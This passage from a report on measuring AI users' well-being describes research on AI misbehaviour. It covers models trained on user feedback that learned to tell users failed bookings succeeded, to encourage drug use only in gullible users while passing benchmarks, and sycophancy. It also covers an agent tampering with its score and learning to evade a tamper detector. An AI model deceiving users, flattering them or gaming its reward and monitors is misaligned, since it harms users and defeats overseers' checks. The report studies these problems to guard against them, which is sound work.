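With invented values of 0.02 for $\sigma_g$ and 0.06 for $\sigma_b$, that is 10%. The best-rated of ten candidates would look about 0.10 points better than the average one, but would improve people's lives by only 0.01 points. The precautions in the earlier sections, such as fixed wording and an overnight gap, leave an assistant fewer ways to shift the rating. If they cut $\sigma_b$ to 0.02, half the advantage would be real, but they can't prevent a change in users' standards.

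### What happened when companies used chat feedback

The evidence on this comes from feedback on chats, such as thumbs and emojis, and not from periodic life ratings.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that user feedback affected both the model's training and the decision to launch it. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI launched it based on the users' response.

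The company's early assessment didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update also changed memory and the freshness of the data, which may have contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily instead. Using life ratings might seem the natural next step.

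*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported worse behaviour. The researchers repeatedly trained a small safety-tuned model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip.

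In another setting, users told the model about urges such as taking drugs, and only 2% of them were gullible and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the test scores.

The simulated users were language models with instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. The study therefore shows what such a reward can produce, but not how often real people would give one. Its result about the 2% still matters for a life survey, because a small group can raise the average without anyone having looked at how its members were treated.

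Meta has since tried a milder version with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart emoji, and used its predictions as a reward. About 0.1% of messages got a heart. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on this reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger weight by 28%. The chatbot became more effusive. When trained too hard for hearts, it also began ending messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. Both versions scored lower on safety than the baseline, and the one with the larger weight lost more helpfulness.

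A company can't get rid of flattery simply by ignoring user ratings, because flattery has other sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results don't contradict OpenAI's account, since the study covers published training datasets and not thumbs ratings from a live product.

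### How users rated conversations that could harm them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to leave moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief that people were persecuting him, or wrote all of a user's romantic messages. The most common severe cases, those involving distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

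The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its judgements against their own values. Users often expressed regret in these conversations, such as "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted.

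People seem to rate a conversation lower once they notice the harm. This is the best argument for a slower rating, because a month gives them time to regret the conversation. It would help less with someone who still believes he is being persecuted, and who may even rate his life higher now that somebody agrees with him.

The comparison has weaknesses. Users chose which conversations to rate, an AI model classified them imperfectly, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Anthropic's preference model, which predicts which replies people prefer and supplies a reward in training, also looked less biased than the thumbs ratings. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, the share of disempowering replies changed little.

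Training directly on life ratings would be harder than training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A monthly score might follow a hundred conversations, making it hard to determine which replies affected it. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals are hard to model, and Williams and colleagues found that training became unstable when they tried to optimise over longer conversations. Choosing between two finished versions avoids this problem because it only requires comparing their average ratings. A company is therefore more likely to optimise life ratings through product decisions, and it may not think of this as training on them.

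### Decoupled approval

There is a training method designed for feedback that a system can interfere with. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, begin with an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is, and learns to change her so that she becomes easier to satisfy. Their method has four steps:

1. The system draws two possible actions at random, independently of each other but with the same probabilities.
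2. It carries out the first.
3. A supervisor says how much they approve of the second.
4. Training makes the second action more or less likely, depending on that approval.

Suppose helping the user earns an approval of 5 and tampering with the feedback earns 1, but tampering also adds 10 to the recorded score. In ordinary training, helping scores 5 and tampering scores 11, so the system learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, a system that tampers half the time adds an average of 5 points to the score for whichever action the supervisor judges. Helping then averages 10 and tampering averages 6, so the system learns to help.

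In symbols, let $k$ be the action the supervisor judges, $\delta(k)$ the true approval, $c$ the amount that tampering adds, and $\pi(k)$ the probability of choosing $k$. The average training step is proportional to

$$E[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] = E[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] + E[c]\;E[\nabla \log \pi(k)]$$

The last factor is zero because probabilities add up to one, so the system can't make every action more likely at once. The tampering term therefore disappears. The two terms separate only because the system draws its two actions independently.

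Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and could corrupt its own score by moving blocks. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes. The better of two decoupled methods reduced that to 6%, the same as for an agent whose score could not be corrupted. Approval without decoupling gave 18% with the same type of training, so some of the improvement came from using approval at all. The approval was simulated and accurate, whereas human approval is often inaccurate.

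The method solves only part of the problem with the satisfied user. If the assistant makes her more generous about everything, her generosity adds the same amount to every score and cancels out, like the 10 points. But if she has come to enjoy flattery after a year of it, she will sincerely approve of a flattering reply more than she used to when the supervisor asks about one. The feedback still reaches the system uncorrupted, but the true approval $\delta(k)$ has changed, and training now follows it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a similar process "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives end up in its users' preferences through long contact.

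Life ratings don't fit the method in any case, because it requires approval of one particular action. A life rating covers everything that happened in a month, and a user can't rate the month she would have had with a different assistant.

### Monitoring, rejecting and training

| Policy | How scores affect the next assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | They don't, if developers can't react to them | Harm may continue after the scores reveal it |
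| Reject harmful releases | A version with clearly lower ratings doesn't stay in use | Repeated attempts turn rejection into training |
| Train on the scores | Every adjustment favours higher ratings | Influencing the rating pays as well as helping |

In the example with ten candidates, choosing the best-rated one raised ratings by 0.10 points and improved lives by 0.01. If the company only rejects the worst-rated candidate and chooses among the other nine on other grounds, ratings rise by about 0.01 on average. This removes nearly all of the pressure towards influencing ratings, but it also gives up nearly all of the small real improvement. It still protects against a disaster, such as a version that lowers ratings by 0.3.

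Low ratings can veto a release, but high ratings shouldn't excuse one. The GPT-4o launch is a good example of why, and OpenAI has since said it will block launches over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts to stop releases that users would like less, but only alongside other checks, because hearts mostly capture a positive tone.

A veto can also turn into training if a company keeps adjusting a rejected version until its ratings recover. Training against a detector failed in an experiment by Uesato and colleagues, who penalized one agent whenever the detector caught it tampering. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes. The researchers suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system at all. After a rejection, the company should have to find out what went wrong, fix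 it, and publish how many attempts it made.

Life ratings are too slow to stop most releases in advance. A monthly rating takes at least a month to show a drop, and new models now arrive every month or two. In practice the company would release the new version, keep a random group of users on the old one for a few months, and withdraw the new one if its users gave lower ratings than that group.

Monitoring alone puts no pressure on the assistant as long as its developers can't respond to the scores. If they see the scores fall every month, somebody will start adjusting the assistant. A long delay before they see the scores would help, but whether that delay is kept depends on who controls the scores.

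### Unused scores and reserved scores

The drawback of monitoring alone is that unused scores help nobody. Users took the trouble to answer, and it is hard to defend a company that watches their lives get worse without changing anything. *Position* (2026) argues that people need language models optimised for their well-being, and warns that optimising for short-term approval can work against their long-term interests. Sharma and colleagues also want research on training that takes long-term outcomes into account. A company that refuses to use life ratings will still optimise something, most likely thumbs ratings or subscriptions, and a life rating is probably a better target than either.

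The company can use some ratings and reserve others as a check, much as machine-learning researchers keep test questions out of a model's training data. It might draw 80% of respondents at random, use their ratings in product decisions, and withhold the other 20%'s ratings from everyone who makes those decisions. If version B of the assistant beat version A only by luck, or because B treated the first group differently, the reserved group won't show the same advantage.

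But a random reserve can't reveal an influence that reaches everybody. If B has led all its users to rate as a 7 what they used to rate as a 5, the reserved users will do the same. The company therefore also needs to reserve some measures that it never uses to choose a version, such as how many days last week users saw a friend, or how they rate the characters in anchoring vignettes. Suppose life satisfaction rises by 0.4 points in both groups, but time with friends stays flat and the vignette characters get higher ratings too. People's lives may have improved in some other way, but a change in standards is the more likely explanation.

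A reserve also loses independence with use. The first time a company withdraws a version because of the reserved measures, it begins selecting on them, and if it does so after every release, they will be no more independent than the main rating. The company could slow this by opening the reserve once a year and bringing in new people and some new questions after each decision based on it. The new questions would have no past results to compare with, so part of the reserve has to stay the same, and the company has to act on that part rarely.

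## What is lost when the assistant cannot see the scores

Suppose a user rates her life 7 in January, 5 in February and 3 in March. If she never mentions how she feels, a blinded assistant will keep suggesting recipes in the same cheerful tone. Many therapists, by contrast, regularly see their patients' questionnaire scores so that they can change the treatment when someone gets worse. If this practice, called progress feedback, helps patients, hiding a falling score from an assistant may do harm.

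### How therapists use scores

The patient usually fills in a questionnaire at every session. In the simplest systems, the therapist sees only the score. More advanced systems compare it with an expected course of recovery, calculated from the records of earlier patients. The software warns the therapist that the patient is "not on track" if she is doing much worse than expected. Some systems then add clinical support tools, such as further questions about her motivation and her relationship with the therapist, and advice on solving the problem.

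Therapists seem to need the warning that scores provide. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which therapists had to predict which of their 550 patients were likely to get worse. They named 3, but 40 got worse. An assistant could easily be as optimistic about a user who only asks it for help with spreadsheets.

The largest summary of the evidence is *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 21,699 patients. It compared treatment that included feedback with the usual treatment.

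| Patients or studies | Extra improvement in symptoms, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All patients | 0.15 |
| Patients not on track | 0.17 |
| Not on track, raw scores only | 0.04 |
| Not on track, scores compared with expected recovery | 0.12 |
| Not on track, clinical support tools added | 0.36 |
| Studies that judged the outcome by the feedback questionnaire | 0.19 |
| Studies that used a separate outcome questionnaire | 0.08 |

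If the overall effect on symptoms carried over to life satisfaction, it would be about 0.3 points on the British question. Feedback also reduced dropout from 24.5% to 20.9%. The share of patients who got worse was 4.6% with feedback and 5.4% without. That difference could be due to chance, which is disappointing for a method meant to catch deterioration.

The last two rows of the table support blinding. The benefit looks more than twice as large when researchers judge it by the questionnaire the therapist has been watching. The 2024 review by de Jong and colleagues suggests this could be because patients who know that a particular score is getting attention start to give more socially desirable answers. But this comparison is between different studies, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The reviewers also tested many such differences without correcting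 for the number of tests, so this one may be due to chance.

Kendrick, El-Gohary and colleagues (2016), in *Routine use of patient reported outcome measures (PROMs) for improving treatment*, reviewed the evidence on common disorders such as depression and anxiety. According to the meta-analysis by de Jong and colleagues, the review found no overall effect on outcomes, but an effect of 0.22 standard deviations among patients not on track. It called for better studies, including of possible harms, especially in primary care, where most people with these disorders are treated. *Do PROMS improve outcomes in patients with depression in primary care?* also concludes that there is too little evidence on using questionnaires to monitor treatment in primary care. This is probably the setting most relevant to the maker of a general-purpose assistant, because a family doctor, more than a therapist,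 deals with whatever people bring in, and it is where the evidence is weakest.

Two trials from 2018 had different results. In British primary-care therapy services, Delgadillo and colleagues warned some therapists about patients who were not on track, and those patients did better than similar patients whose therapists got no warnings. However, the warned therapists had also learned how to work through obstacles with their supervisors. In Chile, Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano found no benefit from warnings alone. According to the 2024 review, warnings can demoralise therapists who have no instructions on what to do next, and feedback may harm some patients with very severe disorders.

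### Would an assistant do as well?

An assistant that saw the scores would have an advantage over therapists because it could use every one. In a Dutch trial that the meta-analysis cites, only half of the therapists actively used the feedback reports, and feedback was effective only for that half.

But the assistant would need more than the score to use it well. Raw scores did almost nothing for patients who were not on track, and a 3 out of 10 is a raw score. The company would have to write and test the equivalent of a clinical support tool for its assistant. The assistant would also have to cope with false alarms. In *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice*, about 20% of the patients who had clearly worsened by the fourth session had clearly improved by the end, though the numbers were small. An assistant with persistent memory might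 still treat such a person as fragile months after she recovered.

Part of the benefit of progress feedback in therapy may come from helping weaker therapists catch up. *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists* bases the finding in its title on six trials with 131 therapists and 4,549 patients. A company's users mostly talk to the same few models, so there is less of a gap to close.

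Therapists overestimate their own success, so they too have a reason to welcome a flattering score. But a therapist can lose her licence, and she often has a supervisor who goes through difficult cases with her. Nobody reviews most conversations with an assistant in this way, and its maker can use rising scores to sell the product.

A therapist who responds badly to low scores can harm only her own patients. If 10 million people shared their scores with an assistant and 15% of them rated their lives below 5 (invented figures), the assistant's way of responding to low scores would reach 1.5 million people, whether it helped or harmed them. That reach is a reason to test score-sharing before offering it to everyone, but a poor reason to rule it out permanently.

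The test has to compare the same assistant with and without access to the scores. The *GenAI-DBT* trial of mindfulness chatbots compared different ways of teaching, so it can't show what a score adds. A company could randomly assign volunteers to an assistant that sees no scores, one that sees raw scores, or one that sees scores and follows a plan written by clinicians. The company should judge the result by a rating that none of the assistants can see. Each group needs about 700 people for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations, and about 2,450 for a benefit of 0.08.

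### When a rating signals danger

When one person taps 0 and may be in danger, the survey organisation can pass the rating to a human service, show information on the form about getting help, or tell the assistant. Average scores don't help it decide what to do.

A life rating is a poor way to choose whom to telephone, although a trained caller can ask what is wrong and call an ambulance. In an invented example, a million people answer each month, and 1% of them rate their lives 0 or 1. Calling all 10,000 for 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. Perhaps 300 of them are in immediate danger, while another 700 people in danger gave higher ratings and get no call.

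Respondents would also learn that a very low rating leads to a phone call. If a fifth of those who would have tapped 0 or 1 tapped 3 instead, the average would barely move, but the share of very low ratings would drop from 1% to 0.8%. The company could then wrongly report a 20% fall in severe unhappiness.

Showing everyone the same information about help after they submit a rating, whatever the rating was, reveals nothing to the assistant and can't affect that month's answer. But the information is easy to ignore, and someone in despair may not have the energy to look up a phone number. A button that requests a call from a person would make the next step easier, as long as someone does call.

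Telling the assistant about a score of 0 can help because the user may well open the assistant that same night, even if she would never ring a helpline. But the assistant can't visit her, and it may misread a 0 from someone who is furious with her landlord. A blinded assistant can still respond if she mentions the 0 herself.

For an anonymous monthly question, the fixed text and the call-back button seem the best combination. A survey that invites comments needs more safeguards, because somebody may write that they intend to kill themselves that evening. The organisation should have trained staff read comments promptly or leave out the comment box. If staff decide that telling the assistant is the only way to reach someone, they should tell it, record that they did, and check whether the trend changes when that person's later ratings are left out.

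### What the law requires

California and China both require some chatbots to respond to distress, but neither requires a company to show its chatbot a survey score.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant with persistent memory may therefore be covered if people also use it for company.

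The operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made, without any personal information. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", though, as the Daily Journal points out, it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. An operator might choose a standard questionnaire, but the law doesn't require the operator to share the answers with the chatbot. A low rating of one's life is not in itself an expression of suicidal thoughts.

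China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that work assistants and similar tools are exempt if they don't offer such interaction, and that the rules probably don't apply to providers outside China.

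シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) gives the full final text in Japanese. Under Article 13, a provider that discovers extreme emotion in a user must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If it discovers a clear threat to life, such as a suicide attempt, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the first draft also required providers to hand such cases to human operators. The final article does not mention operators. The highest fine, for violations that endanger life or health and cause actual harm, is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

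These duties depend on what the provider discovers, which is a problem for a provider that runs the survey itself. Article 18 requires a provider that finds signs of excessive dependence to show a conspicuous reminder that the content comes from an AI. Suppose a user rates her reliance on the chatbot 10 out of 10. The rules don't mention ratings, but a regulator could argue that the provider now knows about her dependence and has to act on an answer it promised to keep out of the product. A provider that never receives individual answers avoids this problem.

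Under Article 16, a provider may not give interaction data to third parties without the user's clear consent, unless another law allows it. An outside survey organisation that needs to know when a user's last conversation ended should therefore ask for her permission when she joins.

### Sharing some scores and withholding others

A company can let its assistant see one measure and withhold another. The shared measure might be a weekly set of questions about mood, sleep and whatever the user wants to work on. The assistant can ask these questions itself and talk about the answers, because nobody will use them to judge the product. The monthly life rating stays on a form outside the assistant.

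The assistant still cannot see the life rating, but the shared answers will help it predict that rating. The survey also now evaluates an assistant that is given its users' moods. The company should offer the weekly questions to everyone, or to a random group that it analyses separately, so that the survey still represents all users. Answering every week may also change how people answer the monthly form, so the two should fall on different days, and a comparison group should answer only the monthly form.

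Having both measures also provides a check on the assistant. If weekly mood rises by 0.8 points over a year and life satisfaction by only 0.1 (invented figures), the assistant may have taught people to give it cheerful answers. Mood and life satisfaction can also differ without any such influence, so it is worth asking one identically worded question in both measures.

Another compromise is to show the assistant a user's life rating only when she asks. The assistant will then have seen a score before she gives her later ratings. Users who share are also unlikely to be typical, since they may be more attached to the assistant or having a worse year. Removing their ratings would distort the average, so those ratings should stay in the main series, with the date of sharing recorded.

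To find out how sharing affects later ratings, the company can show a share button to a random half of respondents and compare the average ratings of everyone in each half, whether or not they shared. People in the other half can still share if they ask. If the button leads an extra 10% of people in its half to share, and sharing raises their later ratings by 0.5 points, the average in that half rises by 0.05. Detecting a difference that small takes about 22,700 people in each half, so a smaller survey could miss it.

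The third option is to release scores after a delay, but a three-month delay removes most of their value for noticing and supporting a user who has got worse. If the assistant learns in June that she gave a 3 in March, she may have recovered or already found help. The delay also only partly prevents the score from affecting how the assistant treats her, because people who are unhappy in one month are often unhappy a few months later.

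If the assistant receives a user's scores only after she has submitted the year's last rating, they can't influence how it treats her during that year's series. But if she stays in the survey for a second year, the assistant will start that year with twelve of her scores. The organisation can either recruit new people each year or withhold the scores until she has left the survey permanently.

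## Who should run the ratings: the developer or an independent body

The custodian is the body that controls the questions, sampling, raw scores, analysis and publication. If the assistant can't see a user's scores until she has left the survey, the custodian has to keep them until then. The developer, a university or a statistical office can be the custodian, or several bodies can divide the work.

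| What a custodian controls | A choice that would flatter the product | Who could make the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Asking about satisfaction but not reliance | An outside body, with public wording |
| Sampling | Leaving out people who closed their accounts | An outside body, from the developer's list |
| Invitations | Sending them just after a popular update | An outside body |
| Raw scores | Discarding careless answers only when they are low | An outside body |
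| Links to usage logs | Defining "heavy user" after seeing the scores | The developer, under rules fixed in advance |
| Analysis | Trying ten comparisons and reporting the best | An outside body, with a second team checking |
| Publication | Dropping a bad year | An outside body, on a fixed date |

This can happen without anyone cheating. An analyst who expects good news may look harder for errors when the average rating falls than when it rises.

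### When the developer does everything

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) asks whether AI is good for the people who use it. Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists three sources of data: a survey, interviews by Anthropic Interviewer, and usage records from personal accounts. In March, 2,192 Claude users answered questions about their life satisfaction, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships, and 624 of them answered again in September.

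About 70% of respondents said in March that their lives were going well or very well. According to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), time spent with Claude was almost unrelated to well-being, while people who used AI deliberately tended to score higher. Life satisfaction did not change significantly by September, but the average score for capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27 points.

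The same figures can support different headlines. Anthropic emphasised how people use Claude, while Infobae's column *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026) was more worried about the young. The largest fall was on a statement about gaining new skills and knowledge, which Anthropic interprets as a slower sense of progress rather than a loss of ability. The columnist finds that reasonable but not reassuring, because at 20, feeling that you have stopped growing is almost the same as having stopped. Whoever controls publication chooses which interpretation most readers see first. Anthropic did publish the fall, and it plans a study of young people that will include non-users.

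The developer's great advantage is its logs. Anthropic could check whether changes in people's use of Claude explained the fall in self-rated capabilities, and found no evidence that they did. It could also see how Claude had changed. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that between spring and September, the share of conversations containing flattering replies fell from 8% to 1% for women and from 2.6% to 0.5% for men. An outsider comparing the two surveys would probably not have known that Claude had become less flattering in between.

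Anthropic itself states most of the study's weaknesses. Participants were paid volunteers, heavy users and subscribers were overrepresented, and the study had no comparison group of non-users. Anthropic wrote the questions, which are not validated scales. Only 28% of participants completed the second survey, and people who had cut their use of Claude were more likely to drop out.

That last pattern can distort a trend. In an invented example, half of all users cut back and become 0.2 points more satisfied, while the other half don't change. The true average rises by 0.10. If 20% of those who cut back return for the second survey, against 37% of the rest, the average rise among those who return is

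$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.2 + 0.37 \times 0}{0.20 + 0.37} \approx 0.07$$

so the survey misses nearly a third of the improvement. It would miss the same share of a decline.

The capabilities score may have fallen for reasons unrelated to Claude. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which may make them feel less able. Initial elevation could also have made March's answers slightly too high, although the other three scores did not fall significantly. Surveying some users for the first time in September would test for initial elevation.

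The wording may matter even more. HuffPost Greece reports that people who said they had lost a skill did not rate their capabilities lower, and that the researchers suspect many now count what they can do with AI's help. The words "without help from other people or software" would prevent this change of meaning. An outside custodian might also have overlooked them, but it would have had no product that benefits from leaving them out.

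The interviews are harder to interpret than the survey because people were talking to a version of Claude. Of 535 people who talked about skills, 80% mentioned a skill that was new or had improved, and 15% mentioned one that had got worse.

### Sharing the work or hiring it out

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab divided the research for their joint paper, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by type of data. OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million interactions and surveyed users, while MIT ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. MIT had registered its plan for the trial in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis later.

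The trial produced an unfavorable finding for ChatGPT, that longer daily use went with worse outcomes. Participants chose how much to use it, so this does not prove that use caused those outcomes. MIT also published its own report on the trial. The joint paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, was a less equal arrangement, with four OpenAI employees listed as primary authors and seven MIT researchers as contributing authors. To protect privacy, OpenAI's automated analysis returned only classifications, so outsiders have to trust that the software classified the conversations correctly.

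A developer can also pay a polling company to ask its questions. YouGov asked the questions for the first Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 that Anthropic (2026) weighted to match the population. A panel like YouGov's includes people who have never used the product. It also reaches few heavy users, since only 2,717 respondents used AI every day both for work and in their personal lives, and its answers aren't linked to anyone's usage logs.

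In that survey, 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. People who distrust a company's decisions may also hesitate to tell it how dependent they feel, though the question didn't cover keeping survey answers private. Anthropic published this unfavorable result, but it could have withheld it, because a client that hires a polling firm to do independent fieldwork still decides what to publish.

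### Working without the company

Outside researchers have studied users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, without getting data from the company. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users and asked them to donate their chat histories. Of these users, 237 donated a total of 4,664 sessions.

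The donated chats revealed companionship use that a survey question had missed. Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. However, four in five people donated no chats, and those with the most painful or embarrassing ones may well be among them.

The follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed people again about a year later. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 (37.1%) returned. The researchers could not contact almost 60% of the original participants because they were no longer active on Prolific, where they had been recruited. Of the remaining 478 or so, 92% took part. A custodian that held participants' email addresses and had permission to use them could have kept many more.

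People with higher well-being in the first survey were less likely to return, as were those who had used chatbots more intensively. Comparing the two averages could therefore show a fall in well-being even if nobody's well-being had changed. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which meant estimating each person's chance of returning from what they knew about them and adjusting their models for it. This method cannot fully remove bias from differences they did not measure.

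Of those who returned, 108, or a quarter, had stopped using chatbots. A developer that surveys only active users would have missed them, including anyone who left because the product was making them miserable.

The follow-up also shows that independent researchers make ordinary measurement mistakes. They changed the companionship question from choosing one main purpose to rating each purpose separately, which made the two surveys' companionship results hard to compare. They also could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its models during the year.

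Recruitment is also expensive for outsiders. Participants received $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second, about $9,100 in total before any fees to Prolific. A developer can reach the same number of its own users with one email.

Outsiders can still run experiments. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely and spent more time with other people. The effect on loneliness was small (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03) but was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI. Participants knew what they had given up, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

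This experiment is a reason to worry about the users missing from Anthropic's second survey. If cutting back on AI makes people less lonely, the users most likely to have dropped out are also the most likely to have become less lonely.

These studies covered different products, people and questions, so they don't establish that developers find no harm and outsiders do. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* found both that people who used chatbots more intensively overall had higher well-being and that companionship use went with lower well-being. Comparing a company's results with an outsider's would show the effect of the custodian only if both had asked the same questions of similar people.

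### Outside questions about inside data

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot in which a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations. These outside researchers wrote their own questions, such as what task the user was working on. Claude answered the questions for each conversation, and software grouped the answers. The researchers received only descriptions and counts of the groups.

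According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic kept the right to review its partners' work for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information and research accuracy. The partners were otherwise free to publish, even if the findings were inconvenient.

"Research accuracy" is the broadest of these rights. Anthropic used it to request corrections to descriptions of its method, which is sensible because its staff know the method best. But in a dispute about whether users are getting lonelier, a developer could present almost any objection to a conclusion as a concern about accuracy.

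Anthropic removed or redacted only 1.9% of the groups for Stanford, 3.33% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR, and gave a reason each time. It also removed the answers to one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded prompt had made them misleading. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which also produced the study of users' well-being, made the final decision about what to share. The company chose partners it already knew and trusted, and paid for the analysis.

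The Stanford partner was the lab of Diyi Yang, a senior researcher on the Character.AI studies. So the same people can be fully independent of one company and rely on another for data. Nothing suggests that this affected their work, but researchers who hope for more data have a reason to stay on good terms with the company that supplies it.

The pilot isn't yet set up to collect ratings from the same people for twelve months. Each study used its own random sample, and Anthropic's privacy assessment relies on this. Anthropic says it would reconsider if it ever supported research that follows people over time. It also found the pilot slow and resource-intensive.

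### What conflicts of interest do to results

The best evidence on whether a study's funder affects its results comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked, so if 50% of other studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions.

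The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they were more often well blinded. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Some of the difference in results may be innocent, since companies may test treatments that are more likely to work. The rest probably comes from choices that quality checklists don't cover, such as what to compare a treatment with. An AI company could likewise collect its ratings properly but compare its users only with people who are worse off.

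Social media companies have also been able to keep their research private. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on most other problems, more girls said Instagram helped than said it did harm. Both interpretations deserved consideration, but outsiders could not have examined either one without the leak.

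Reuters reported in November 2025 on court filings about another study, Project Mercury. In 2020 Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of stopping Facebook use. According to the filings, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing. The filings come from plaintiffs suing Meta, so they aren't neutral, and Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. But Nielsen's involvement did not get the results published.

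Meta paid for a series of studies of the 2020 American election and its staff handled the raw data, but outside academics had the final say over the papers. In one of them, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that leaving Facebook for six weeks instead of one improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" because it depended on Meta's willingness to take part.

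### Can European law open the logs?

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers access to companies' internal data without the companies' permission. Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national regulator can request data to study systemic risks, including serious harm to mental well-being. This applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

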